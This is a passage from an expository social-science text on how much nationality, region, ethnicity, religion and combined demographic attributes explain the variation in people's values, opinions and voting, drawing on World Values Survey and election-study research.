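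The first study is better evidence that such differences exist than of how large they are. Only 23 to 44 people in each country wrote about any one value, and each country's participants all came from one part of it. Brazilian answers were on average more than twice as long as Indian ones, so Brazilians had more opportunity to mention any given behaviour. The researchers had trouble interpreting some of the Indian answers, which participants had written in English.

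Hanel and colleagues cite evidence that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In most European countries, people who value equality more also tend to support gender equality more, but in Turkey the relation was slightly negative.

Anyone who combines countries' ratings of equality to guide a decision could therefore find that the countries agree on the abstract value but disagree about every policy that applies it. Surveys of abstract values may understate how much nationality matters for practical questions.

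### Do survey scales hide national differences?

People may rate their own patience by comparing themselves with the people around them. A fairly patient person in a very patient country might then give themselves an average score. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. If it is strong, countries could differ greatly in patience but have almost the same average self-ratings.

Suppose everyone unconsciously subtracts half of their country's true average from their own rating. The gaps between countries then shrink by half, and the between-country variance falls to a quarter of its true size. The within-country variance stays the same, because everyone in a country subtracts the same amount. If country explains 10% of the variance in the survey data, the observed ratio of between-country to within-country variance is 1 to 9. The true ratio is 4 to 9, so country actually explains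 about 31%. If people subtracted the whole national average, the survey data would show no national differences, however large they were.

National differences in how people use response scales can make country appear to explain more or less of the variation in opinions than it does. When people in some countries agree more readily with any statement, the measured differences between countries grow, while a preference for the ends of the scale increases the variance within a country.

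Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both problems as explanations for their results. Surveys can also detect very large national differences on moral questions, where Pakistani and Dutch respondents gave almost entirely different answers about sexual morality on an ordinary ten-point scale. But those questions ask people to judge an act rather than themselves, so comparison with neighbours is less of a problem than when people rate their own patience or generosity.

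The preference measures from Falk and colleagues allow a rough check on self-ratings, because some rely more on concrete choices than others. For example, people say how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or a comparable sum in local currency, they would give to charity, which doesn't require comparing themselves with anyone.

| Preference | Weight given to a concrete choice | Share of variance between countries |
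|---|---|---|
| Patience | 71% | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 64% | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | 52% | 12.0% |
| Risk taking | 47% | 9.0% |
| Trust | 0% | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | 0% | 7.0% |

Country explains more of the variance in preferences whose measures rely more heavily on concrete choices, as one would expect if self-ratings hide some national differences because people compare themselves with their neighbours. The evidence is weak, because there are only six preferences and they differ in other ways. People in different countries may also interpret the sums of money differently, although the researchers adjusted them to local household incomes. Even for patience, whose measure relies most on concrete choices, more than 86% of the variance was within countries. Self-ratings probably do understate national differences, but there is little sign that most of the variance would lie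 between countries if the questions were better.

A country's average can depend heavily on which question is asked. Falk and colleagues compared their national averages with those for similar questions in the World Values Survey. The correlation for trust was 0.49 across 60 countries. It was only 0.20 between altruism and the importance of doing something for the good of society, and 0.09 between patience and the importance of teaching children thrift. A ranking of countries by patience or altruism may therefore depend as much on the choice of question as on differences between the countries.

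### Subnational regions and neighbouring countries

Falk and colleagues also grouped the 76 countries into seven clusters, such as Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, and South and East Asia. With countries weighted equally, the cluster averages imply that region explains about 7% of the variance in patience but only 1% to 3% in the other preferences. Patience is an exception because Western Europe averages 0.49 standard deviations above the world mean and the cluster of the United States, Canada and Australia averages 0.73 above it, while all the other clusters are close to the mean or slightly below.

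At the smaller scale, the researchers predicted each preference from a person's sex, age, self-rated math skill and country. They then replaced country with subnational region, usually a state or province.

| Preference | Seven clusters alone | Country, with personal attributes | Subnational region, with personal attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 7% | 17% | 21% |
| Risk taking | 3% | 17% | 22% |
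| Positive reciprocity | 2% | 13% | 22% |
| Negative reciprocity | 1% | 11% | 18% |
| Altruism | 2% | 13% | 19% |
| Trust | 3% | 11% | 17% |

Using regions instead of countries raises the share of variance explained by 4 to 9 percentage points. Chance accounts for some of this increase, but with about 78,000 respondents, even 1,000 extra groups would add only about 1.3 points by chance. Differences between interviewers, who often work in one area, could add more. Even when the explained share includes these effects, about four-fifths of the variance is between people with the same attributes in the same region.

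Some countries vary much more from region to region than others. Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the cultural fixation index for pairs of regions within four large populations, using regions with at least 100 respondents. The average was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Two typical Indian regions are about as far apart on this index as the United States and Japan, which have a value of 0.115.

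The average distance between Indian regions is greater than the distance between India as a whole and the United States (0.093). This is possible because regional differences in opposite directions cancel out in a national average, so the average can be closer to another country than many of the regions are to each other. Part of the distance between Indian regions may come from translation, since the regions use different languages, and part may reflect differences in religion or ethnic group.

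The American figure is small enough that chance could explain much of it. If two regions have identical opinions and *n* respondents each, the formula for fixed answer categories gives an average index of about 1/*n*. With 100 respondents in each region, that is 0.01, the same as the American result. Larger samples would reduce this error, but either way, American regions differ very little on average across the survey's questions. Knowing that someone lives in Texas rather than Ohio therefore adds little to knowing that they are American. In India, knowing someone's region can add about as much as knowing which of two fairly distant countries they live in.

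Bentzen and colleagues compared regions in far more countries. For the questions about what is important in life, they used 435,241 respondents in 2,252 districts across 109 countries. They removed the differences between countries and calculated how much districts within the same country differed. The differences were again larger for religion than for the other topics, so region, like nationality, is likely to be most useful for predicting how religious someone is.

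Neighbouring countries are often similar, but not always. On the fixation index, China's distance is 0.057 from Vietnam and 0.073 from South Korea, compared with 0.150 from the United States. But it is 0.240 from Pakistan, another neighbour. Wealthy Western countries can also differ widely. The United States is close to Canada (0.026) and Britain (0.046), but slightly further from Norway (0.124) than from Japan. Labels such as "Asian" or "Western" therefore group together countries with large differences.

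### Are national values diverging?

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) examined how national differences changed between 1981 and 2022. They used 406,185 responses to the World Values Survey from 76 countries that had taken part more than once, and selected 40 questions that appeared in every wave. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured the standard deviation of those averages in each wave, which increases as countries move further apart.

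National averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, and they diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. Between the first and last waves, the standard deviation of national averages rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance between countries on homosexuality became nearly six times as large. If the variance within countries stayed the same, nationality now explains much more of the variation in people's views on homosexuality than it did in the 1980s.

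Australia and Pakistan show how this happened. Between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The average acceptability of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan. More generally, average acceptance of personal freedom grew in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed fairly stable in Asia and Africa.

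Some of the apparent divergence could have come from a wider range of countries joining the survey. To check this, the researchers looked at 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so new participants cannot explain all of the change. But they were no further apart in the 2010s. On the seven questions where divergence increased the most, the increase also came mostly before the fifth wave (2005–2009), with little afterwards. National values have therefore diverged since the 1980s, but it is doubtful that they still are diverging.

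Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the same period, but geographic distance became a better predictor of how much two countries' values differ. If this trend continues, knowing which part of the world a person lives in will help more in predicting their values, and also knowing their country will add less.

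## Ethnic group and religion

Most of the variance in survey answers lies within countries, but ethnic group explains only about 1% of the variance in a typical country, roughly a sixth of the share that lies between countries. Religion also predicts answers less well than nationality does across a broad range of questions. It matters much more for some topics, such as tradition, where the questions may be partly about religion.

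### What surveys record as ethnicity

In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015) tested how well ethnic group predicts opinions in 76 countries. They used the World Values Survey and the European Values Study from 1981 to 2008, and kept all questions about norms, values and attitudes except those that were worded inconsistently or made sense in only one country. This left 808 questions. Sixty of them had several unordered answers, such as whether income, safety or pleasant colleagues matter most in a job. They turned each answer to these into a separate yes-or-no question, for a total of 941. On average, each country had data for 294 of the 941, with about 1,500 respondents per question.

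*Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, reports the same main findings for 76 countries. The more detailed figures are from the 2015 working paper.

The surveys record both a respondent's ethnic group and the language they speak at home, but neither is a good measure of ethnicity everywhere. In Zambia, 99.5% of respondents are categorized as "Black", but they speak 18 languages at home, and the most common, Bemba, is spoken by 37% of them. In Venezuela, all respondents report speaking Spanish, but they differ in racial category. For each country, the researchers chose whichever measure gave groups closest to those in two widely used classifications of the world's ethnic groups. The resulting levels of ethnic diversity correlated at 0.74 and 0.73 with those classifications.

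"Ethnic group" means a language group in Zambia and a racial category in Venezuela. Neither measure shows where a person's ancestors came from, how much the group matters to them or whether they follow its customs. Results can also depend on who is counted in a category. In a large American election survey from 2016, about 2% of white respondents and 2% of Black respondents also identified as Hispanic. Counting them as Hispanic typically raises the estimated Republican vote among Hispanics by two percentage points.

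### Significant differences, small shares

Desmet and colleagues predicted people's answers to each question in each country from their age, sex, education and household income. They then tested whether adding ethnic group significantly improved the prediction. It did in an average of 43% of the tests, compared with about 5% expected by chance if ethnicity had nothing to do with opinion.

The figure was 67% in South Asia, 63% in East Asia, 62% in sub-Saharan Africa and 51% in North America, but only 31% in Western Europe and 17% in Latin America. Desmet and colleagues suggest that ethnicity predicts less in Latin America because people of different races there mostly share a language and a religion. Differences in how ethnicity was coded may also contribute, since the categories were racial in Venezuela but based on home language in Zambia. Where language groups answered the survey in different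 translations, some of the differences between them could also come from the wording.

Adding ethnic group to the other attributes improved the predictions very little, raising the average share of the variance in answers explained from 2.7% to 4.1%.

Ethnicity can be a significant predictor of many answers while explaining little of the variance in them, because samples of 1,500 people are large enough to reveal very small differences. In a country with five ethnic groups, ethnicity needs to add only about 0.6 percentage points to the share of variance explained to be significant at the 5% level. The average increase of 1.4 points is more than twice that. Part of this increase is due to chance, which would add about 0.3 points with five groups and about 1.1 points with 18.

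The fixation index gives a similar result. On average, 1.2% of the variation in answers was between ethnic groups in the same country, compared with 7.4% between countries. The share between ethnic groups was highest in India, where it was still below 7.4%.

Two people chosen at random from the same country gave different answers to an average of 52.9% of the questions. With an index of 1.2%, two people who also belong to the same ethnic group still differ on about 52.3%. For a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, an index of 1.2% corresponds to a gap of about 11 percentage points, such as 55.5% in favour in one group and 44.5% in the other.

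Group membership can explain a small share of the variance in opinion even when a minority differs greatly from everyone else. If 70% of one group and 30% of another favour a policy, group membership explains 16% of the variance when the groups are equal in size, but only 3.5% when the first group is 5% of the population, because most pairs of people who disagree are then both from the majority. This is partly why the index tends to be higher in ethnically diverse countries (a correlation of 0.62).

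The index can also understate differences on questions with many possible answers. Suppose half of group A answers "a" and half answers "b", while half of group B answers "c" and half answers "d". The groups have no answers in common, but the index is only 0.33 because people within each group still disagree. Desmet and colleagues therefore also used a second index, χ² (chi-squared), which compares each group's answers with those of the whole population and equals 1 in this example. It averaged 0.029 across countries, also low, and ranked countries in almost the same order as the first index.

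The ethnic share was small in all seven categories of question, with a fixation index between 1% and 1.7%, though ethnic differences were somewhat larger for religion, morality and national identity. A country's ethnic diversity did not predict how much its people disagreed (a correlation of −0.03). Pakistan and Egypt are ethnically diverse but have fairly uniform opinions, while the reverse is true of Germany and South Korea. People disagreed more in democratic countries (a correlation of 0.59) and in richer ones (0.38), perhaps partly because they felt freer to give unpopular answers.

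### Ethnic differences in opinion and civil war

Small differences between ethnic groups could still have large effects on a society. In the example with 55.5% and 44.5% in favour, ethnic group only weakly predicts a person's opinion, but the two groups have opposite majorities. If political parties or armed movements organise along ethnic lines, they may act on what most of their members want, leaving members who disagree with less influence.

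Desmet and colleagues looked for such an effect in data on civil wars from 1945 to 1999. They counted conflicts that killed more than 1,000 people in total and at least 100 on each side, with an average of at least 100 deaths a year. They tested whether a country was more likely to be at war if it had more ethnic groups, more disagreement in general, or more overlap between ethnicity and opinion, as measured by χ². They controlled for income, geography, earlier conflict and other factors.

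Greater overlap went with more war. Countries were at war in 14.2% of the years in the data, and a one-standard-deviation increase in overlap went with a rise of about 2.2 percentage points in this probability, a relative increase of 15%. Desmet and colleagues put the relative increase at 17% in their 2016 summary, and report that countries with more overlap also provide fewer public goods and are less developed. Ethnic diversity by itself had no significant effect, and more disagreement in general went with slightly less war.

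The surveys began in 1981, after many of the wars, so war could have driven ethnic groups' opinions apart, rather than differences in opinion leading to war. But the relation remained when the researchers used only questions on which the amount of disagreement had been stable over time (a 10% increase in the probability of war), only wars after 1970 (15%), or only those wars and respondents born before 1950 (13%). These checks make reverse causation less likely but don't rule it out, because even the oldest respondents answered after some of the wars.

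Later evidence is mixed. In *Cultural Distance and Ethnic Civil Conflict*, the economist Eleonora Guarnieri studied African ethnic groups, using differences in language to approximate differences in culture. Groups were more likely to fight for control of the government when the group in power was more distant from them. Guarnieri compared the same group at different times, as power passed from one ethnic group to another, so permanent differences between groups can't explain the result.

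*Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* found that cultural distances between ethnic groups and between religious groups were mostly not associated with bad outcomes. It used World Values Survey data on more than 260,000 people in 95 countries and tried 54,600 versions of the analysis. Only distances between geographic regions were consistently associated with bad outcomes, with larger distances linked to more corruption, weaker democracy, lower social mobility and a greater risk of civil conflict.

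Ethnic groups often live in different regions, so the two kinds of distance may partly measure the same thing. Desmet and colleagues found more overlap between ethnicity and opinion in more segregated countries, but the correlation was not statistically significant. It remains unclear whether war is made more likely by ethnic differences in opinion or by people with different opinions living apart.

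### Shared ancestry

Geneticists have had a similar debate about whether small differences between groups matter. In 1972 Richard Lewontin showed that only a small part of human genetic variation is between races, and he questioned whether race was a valid concept. A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Dawkins later replied that a small share can still be important. Edwards pointed out that many genes together can predict a person's group even if each gene is a weak predictor. Survey answers can be combined in the same way to predict a person's group.

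The comparison with genetics doesn't mean that people inherit their opinions genetically. Parents also pass on language, religion, wealth and a place to live, so groups with recent common ancestors can have similar attitudes for reasons unrelated to genes. For example, people learn folktales from others, but according to Desmet and colleagues, a 2013 study found some similarities between how folktales differ among European ethnic groups and how those groups differ genetically.

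For the same reason, economists who use genetic distance to study whole populations usually treat it as a measure of how long ago the populations separated. Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg, for example, used genes that natural selection does not act on. Populations that separated earlier have had more time to develop different customs as well as different genes, so genetic distance can correlate with attitudes even if the genes have no effect on them.

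Cultural differences between countries are also much larger than genetic ones. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared 150 pairs of neighbouring countries and found an average cultural fixation index of about 0.08, roughly ten times the equivalent figure for genes. One would expect this if people learn most of their norms from those around them. Some national averages have also changed within a few decades, far too fast for genetic change.

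Other researchers have found that countries with more genetic diversity are more prone to civil conflict. This finding is about countries, so inferring the opinions of people with a particular ancestry from it would be an ecological fallacy.

### Race and the vote in the United States

Race predicts the vote in American presidential elections much better than ethnic group predicts most survey answers. In 2016 exit polls, about 92% of Black voters, 70% of Hispanic voters and 70% of Asian voters chose the Democrat, while about 60% of white voters chose the Republican. Race therefore predicted Black voters' choices much more accurately than white voters' choices.

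Suppose that 75% of voters are white, 12% are Black and 13% are Hispanic, and that everyone votes for one of the two main candidates. Race then explains about 14% of the variance in the vote, more than ten times the share of variance in opinions that ethnic group explains on average. Guessing that each voter chose their group's majority candidate is right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% without knowing race. Race doesn't explain more because most voters are white, and white voters are divided between the candidates.

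Where people live also helps predict their votes, but more for some ethnic groups than for others. Black voters overwhelmingly support Democrats almost everywhere, so knowing a Black voter's district adds little to a prediction of their vote. The votes of white and Hispanic people vary by region, state, and even congressional district within a state, and knowing a white voter's district can improve the prediction considerably.

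Political scientists have estimated the 2016 vote of each racial group in all 435 congressional districts. National differences between racial groups explained 60% of the variation in these estimates. Regions, states and districts explained another 30%, with districts accounting for twice as much as states.

The 60% is much higher than the 14% for individuals because it describes group averages, which leave out the disagreement within each group. The district estimates are also uncertain because, although the survey covered 28,462 voters, the typical district had 64 respondents, only 13 of whom were not white. The researchers used a statistical model to fill the gaps with information from similar voters elsewhere, and the estimates for Hispanic voters changed by 6 to 10 percentage points depending on the version of the model.

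Many scholars attribute racial differences in voting to strong group identities. Voting may also differ from most survey questions because everyone chooses between the same two candidates, so people with different opinions can make the same choice. Two Black voters who both support the Democrat may disagree about taxes, immigration or abortion. Black Americans' uniform vote is therefore weak evidence that they hold uniform opinions.

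### Religion within and between countries

Many religions have followers in dozens of countries, so researchers can test whether people with the same religion have similar values even when they live under different governments. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) tested this with World Values Survey data on 243,118 people in 88 countries.

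The researchers grouped respondents by country, religious tradition and religious commitment, and used the fixation index to measure the distance between groups. Comparisons within a country show how much religious groups differ under the same laws and government. Comparisons between countries show whether a shared religion makes people more similar even when their laws and governments differ. For example, if religion had no connection with values, Buddhists in Thailand would be no more similar to Buddhists in China than to other people in China.

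People with the same religion and a similar level of commitment had more similar values, both within and between countries. This remained true when the researchers excluded openly religious values, leaving topics such as finance, politics, law and raising children. It also held when they controlled for demographic attributes, the geographic and linguistic distance between groups, and government restrictions on religion.

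Country still predicted people's values better than religion did. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A* about the study, Norenzayan said that cultural differences were much larger between countries than between religions. The overlaps that Hanel and colleagues found are consistent with this, and imply that denomination explains about 5% of the variance. Some of that 5% probably reflects nationality, because many denominations are concentrated in a few countries.

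Level of religious commitment also predicted people's values, separately from religious tradition. People who did not consider themselves religious and rarely attended services had similar values across countries, and their values differed from those of highly religious people. A devout Catholic and a Catholic who never goes to church may therefore have quite different values, but a survey that records only affiliation would put them in the same category.

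White and colleagues also found that denominations of the same world religion were more similar if they shared more of their history, which suggests that religious institutions preserve some differences for a long time. The LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders* reports that Christians, Jews and Buddhists were quite similar to non-religious people on many topics, while Hindus, Druze and people who worship their ancestors were much less similar. These differences may partly reflect where the followers of each religion live.

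### Muslims, Christians and non-religious people in Western Europe

*A Threat to the Occident* (Czymara and Eisentraut, 2020) compared religious groups in Belgium, France, Germany and Sweden. It used European Social Survey data on 1,786 Muslims who were immigrants or children of immigrants, and on people without an immigrant background, of whom about 22,000 were Christian and about 30,000 were non-religious. Respondents read short descriptions of a person with a particular value and rated how similar that person was to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

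The table shows how much higher the average rating was among Muslims than among non-religious people. Negative numbers mean that it was lower.

| What the person in the description values | Belgium | France | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the customs of their religion or family | 1.16 | 1.77 | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| Always following rules | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Living in secure surroundings | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
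| A strong state that ensures their safety | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| Equal treatment for everyone in the world | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Helping the people around them | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Seeking every chance to have fun | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.31 |

The gap was largest for following customs in every country except Sweden, where it was about the same as the gap for wanting a strong state. Muslims also cared more about equal treatment, although the researchers had thought religious people might care less about people outside their group. They suggest that experiencing discrimination may make Muslims value equality more, but they did not test this.

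On several items, Christians' average ratings fell between those of Muslims and non-religious people. In France, the average rating for following customs was 4.80 among Muslims, 4.25 among Christians and 3.03 among non-religious people. The 1.22-point gap between Christians and non-religious people is large. If the two groups are equally large and answers within each have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, being Christian rather than non-religious explains about 16% of the variance. On equal treatment, the same two groups differed by only 0.10 points, which would explain about 0.1% of the variance under the same assumptions.

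The comparison cannot separate the effect of Islam from the effects of migration, because the Muslims in the study were all immigrants or children of immigrants and the Christians were not. Someone whose family came from rural Turkey or Morocco may value tradition because people there value it, whatever their religion. Including Christian immigrants from the same countries would help separate these effects. The Muslims were also much younger, with an average age of 35 compared with 54, but the differences in tradition and conformity remained largely intact after adjusting for age and education, except in Sweden.

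### Affiliation, belief and practice

Surveys can record a person's religious affiliation (the religion they say they belong to), belief (what they think is true, such as whether God exists) and practice (such as attending services and praying). Many also record how religious people consider themselves to be. Affiliation is the most like other demographic attributes, because it places someone in a group without recording what they think or do.

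People can hold religious beliefs without practising a religion. In the World Values Survey sample used in *Do religious beliefs matter for economic values*, 71% of people who attended services less than once a year believed in God, and 67% believed in an immortal soul. Attendance and belief are related, but someone who assumed from their low attendance that these people did not believe in God would usually be wrong.

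Affiliation also only partly predicts how religious people say they are. On a scale from 0 to 10, the Muslims in the European comparison rated their religiosity at 7.5 on average, the Christians at 5.8 and the non-religious people at 2.3. These averages and the spread within each group imply that affiliation explains about 36% of the variance in self-rated religiosity, far more than it explains for most opinions. The rest of the variance is between people in the same group.

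Czymara and Eisentraut tested whether differences in religiosity could explain the differences in values, and found that they could for tradition and conformity. Among people with the same level of religiosity, the gap between Muslims and non-religious people fell from 0.45 to almost zero in Belgium and from 0.32 to 0.05 in France, on the scale of their statistical model. The gap was no longer statistically significant in any of the four countries. In Sweden, Muslims valued tradition and conformity less than equally religious Christians did.

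Religiosity explained much less of the gap between Muslims and non-religious people in how much they value security, which fell only from 0.39 to 0.33 in Belgium and from 0.54 to 0.48 in France. Minority status may be part of the reason, since people who face hostility have more cause to worry about their safety. These adjusted results are less reliable than the simple averages because, as Czymara and Eisentraut warn, the more complex models did not fit the data well by the usual standards.

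How religious people are also contributes to differences between countries. Bentzen and colleagues found that countries differ five to ten times more in how important people consider religion than in how important they consider family, politics or work. Part of this variation came from differences between Christians, Muslims and other religious groups, but a large part came from the strength of people's religious commitment, whatever their tradition.

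Religious belief and religious participation can have opposite relations to the same opinion. In World Values Survey data from 54 countries, people with stronger religious beliefs tended to hold more traditional values and to support democracy less. People who took part in the social side of religion tended to be more interested in politics and to trust institutions more, which usually went with greater support for democracy. A measure that combines belief and participation could therefore show little relation to support for democracy, even though each is related to it.

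### Does religion predict attitudes or consist of them?

People's answers about whether they are religious and whether they try to follow religious customs will be related, because the two questions ask for much of the same information. Czymara and Eisentraut saw this problem in their data. The item about customs mentions religion directly, and their tests showed that it did not measure the same thing among non-religious people as among religious ones. They adjusted their model so that this item could work differently for the non-religious group.

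White and colleagues removed the most obvious overlap between religion and opinion by leaving out questions that mention religion. People of the same religion still had similar values, which is good evidence that religion is related to more than religious belief. But a question can be about religious teaching without mentioning religion. Many religions have rules about divorce, abortion and sex outside marriage. For some believers, accepting those rules is part of following the religion, so their opinion on divorce is not a separate fact that their religion predicts.

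Opinions can also affect religion. Someone who comes to support same-sex marriage may leave a church that opposes it and then tell an interviewer that they have no religion. Interviewing each person only once would then show that non-religious people are more supportive, even if leaving the church changed nobody's mind. Researchers can interview the same people repeatedly to see whether religion or opinion changed first, although many people adopt both from their parents before they are ever surveyed.

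These problems matter less when the only aim is to predict someone's answers, because overlap between the questions makes the prediction more accurate. They matter more when researchers compare religion with nationality or ethnic group. A person's rating of their own religiosity is already a statement about what they believe and value, unlike their country of birth, which can only correlate with their opinions. Using that rating to predict their view of tradition is therefore closer to predicting one attitude from another than to predicting it from a demographic attribute.

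## All demographic attributes together

Race, age, religion and education each predict opinions poorly, but together they might predict them well, in the same way that a person's answers to many survey questions can identify their country. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on voting, because surveys have asked about it in much the same way for decades.

### American votes from 1952 to 2020

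Political scientists used age, gender, race, education and income to try to predict how respondents in the American National Election Studies from 1952 to 2020 had voted for president. They limited these predictions to people who had voted for the Democratic or Republican candidate. They also tried to predict whether people identified as Democrats or Republicans.

They analysed each survey separately, fitting logistic regressions and random forests to 80% of the respondents and testing them on the other 20%. A logistic regression adds up a fixed contribution from each attribute and converts the total into a probability. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can also capture effects that exist only in particular combinations of attributes, such as among older women without a degree. They then repeated the tests with a wider set of attributes that included religion, church attendance,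 region, marital status, home ownership, employment and whether the person lived in a city.

| Average accuracy | Vote, random forest | Vote, logistic regression | Party identity, random forest | Party identity, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attributes | 63.9% | 64.5% | 63.4% | 63.9% |
| Wider set | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% |

The base rate is above 50% because many of these elections were not close. According to the official results, guessing that everyone voted for the winner of the popular vote would have been right for about 54% of two-party voters on average, and for more than 61% in 1964 and 1972. Five attributes therefore raise accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which removes about a fifth of the wrong guesses. The wider set adds another three or four points.

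*Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections* (Calvo, Pons and Shapiro, 2025) used the same surveys and added population density to the five attributes. Its logistic regression had a typical error 6.9% smaller than a model that gave every voter the same probability of voting Republican. The attributes therefore explained about 13% of the variance in the vote (1 − 0.931²), which fits well with an accuracy of about 64%.

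Calvo and colleagues' models did better with a longer list of attributes, explaining about 23% of the variance by the same calculation, and about 33% with a random forest. A model that explains a third of the variance would typically predict about 75% of votes correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the 67.4% in the table. The difference may be partly because they included occupation and whether a person's parents were born abroad, and left out respondents with missing information.

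### Party identity and issue positions

Predictions are much more accurate when the model also includes the party a person identifies with. With the five attributes and a seven-point scale of party identity, accuracy never exceeded 85% before the 1992 election, but it has generally been at least 90% since 1996. Adding people's positions on policy issues raised accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points more on average. Adding everything else in the survey raised it by 7.9 points, but some of those questions came close to measuring the vote itself, such as whether the Democratic candidate was honest. The benefit of this extra information has shrunk as party identity has become a better predictor.

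The accuracy of demographic predictions showed no significant trend over the same seven decades. In 2020 the best demographic models got 34% of voters wrong. The models did become better at ranking voters from least to most likely to vote Republican, but this did not increase the share of voters they predicted correctly.

Predictions from demographics have not become more accurate, although many commentators believe that American parties have become more divided along demographic lines. One reason may be that some divisions grew while others shrank. Between 2012 and 2020, education became a stronger predictor of the vote and race a weaker one. PsyPost's *The political realignment of America* describes a similar pattern in policy views, with smaller differences between racial groups and larger ones between people with different levels of education.

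Party identity is a political attribute so close to the vote that its accuracy in predicting votes is not very informative. Knowing that Republicans vote Republican doesn't explain why they are Republicans. Issue positions are more useful to compare with demographic attributes. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) used logistic regression to predict Americans' party identity from survey answers about their social identities, their issue positions or both. Issue positions predicted party identity much more accurately than social identities did, and adding social identities to issue positions improved accuracy only slightly.

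Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025), in *The Endurance of Identity-Based Voting*, argue that identity, especially race, still dominates voting. They found that race divides American voters far more than income or gender do; the income and gender gaps were only 10 to 12 points in 2020. They compared race with other demographic attributes, so their result does not contradict the finding that issue positions predict better than identities.

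### Britain and continental Europe

Votes are harder to predict in countries with several large parties, because voters have more options. Swatton (2025) compared demographic and ideological predictors of the vote in the British Election Study and the European Election Studies. For Britain, his ideological measures were attitudes to economic redistribution and to the European Union. He left out people's ratings of the parties and where they placed themselves on a left-right scale, because those answers partly restate which party they support.

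In Britain, demographic models were not much better than guessing that everyone voted for the largest party. Ideological models did somewhat better, and came close to models that used a person's previous vote and information about their constituency. Among models without constituency information, only those that used past votes did well on supporters of smaller parties. Swatton found that, among people with similar opinions, supporters of a main party outnumbered supporters of smaller parties, so a main party was usually the better guess.

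The European results are less clear. In each of 15 countries, the margins of error for the demographic and ideological models overlapped, so neither was clearly more accurate. Across countries, the accuracy of the demographic models roughly followed the largest party's vote share, while the combined share of the two largest parties was an upper limit on the accuracy of the ideological models. This suggests that the demographic models mostly predicted the largest party, while the ideological models could often distinguish supporters of the two main parties.

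*The Brexit realignment amid electoral volatility*, an article about the 2024 British election, found that age and education predicted the vote substantially better than they did before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They predicted support for blocs of parties, rather than for the two main parties alone. A model that tries to predict the exact party could therefore miss some of this predictive power.

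### Why the combination adds so little

Demographic attributes are correlated. People with degrees tend to earn more, and older people are more likely to be religious and to own their homes. Once a model includes some of these attributes, the others improve its predictions less than they would alone.

The formula for combining survey answers gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that five attributes each predict the vote with 60% accuracy. If they are independent among people who vote the same way, together they predict it with 71% accuracy. If each pair instead has a correlation of 0.3, the five give only as much information as 2.3 independent ones:

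5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 2.3

Accuracy then falls to 65%. Each additional attribute of the same kind would help less, and no number of them would raise accuracy above 68%. This is only an illustration, since real attributes differ in strength and in how closely they are related. Many are also weaker than those in the example. With a 12-point gender gap, for instance, guessing from gender alone is right only about 56% of the time.

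Correlated attributes sometimes explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 21 democracies in which education and income now predict party support in opposite directions. Since educated people also tend to earn more, the two effects partly cancel out when each attribute is used alone. A model with both attributes can separate the effects. For example, if education and income have a correlation of 0.5 and each explains 1% of the variance in the vote by itself, together they explain 4%, which is still very little.

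An attribute's effect can also depend on another attribute, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a degree might affect the votes of white and Hispanic people differently. Random forests can find interactions that nobody specified in advance, but in the 1952–2020 surveys they were within one percentage point of logistic regression in every comparison. In the work of Calvo and colleagues, a random forest's typical error was 6.4% smaller than that of a logistic regression with the same attributes, so some interactions may be useful. But interactions are hard to estimate because few respondents share any detailed profile.

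The table shows 6,000 voters divided into increasingly specific profiles. The largest sample in the American National Election Studies had about that many voters, and the smallest had 811. The last column gives the standard error (how far chance typically moves a profile's vote share) for a profile split evenly between the parties.

| Attribute added | Number of profiles | Average voters per profile | Standard error of the vote share |
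|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 categories) | 2 | 3,000 | 1 point |
| Age (7) | 14 | 429 | 2 points |
| Race (4) | 56 | 107 | 5 points |
| Education (3) | 168 | 36 | 8 points |
| Income (3) | 504 | 12 | 14 points |
| Population density (3) | 1,512 | 4 | 25 points |
| Region (4) | 6,048 | 1 | – |
| Religion (4) | 24,192 | 0.25 | – |

With all eight attributes, at least three-quarters of the profiles are empty. Voters are also spread unevenly across profiles, so small groups run out of people well before all eight attributes are combined. If one voter in ten is Hispanic and the attributes are independent, a sample of 6,000 has about two Hispanic women aged 25 to 34 with a degree, a high income and a home in a densely populated area, which is too few to tell much about how other women like them vote.

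A logistic regression avoids this problem by assuming that each attribute has the same effect on everyone, apart from any interactions the researcher adds. It can then estimate the effect of a degree from all the graduates in the sample. But it will miss any group in which a degree has an unusual effect.

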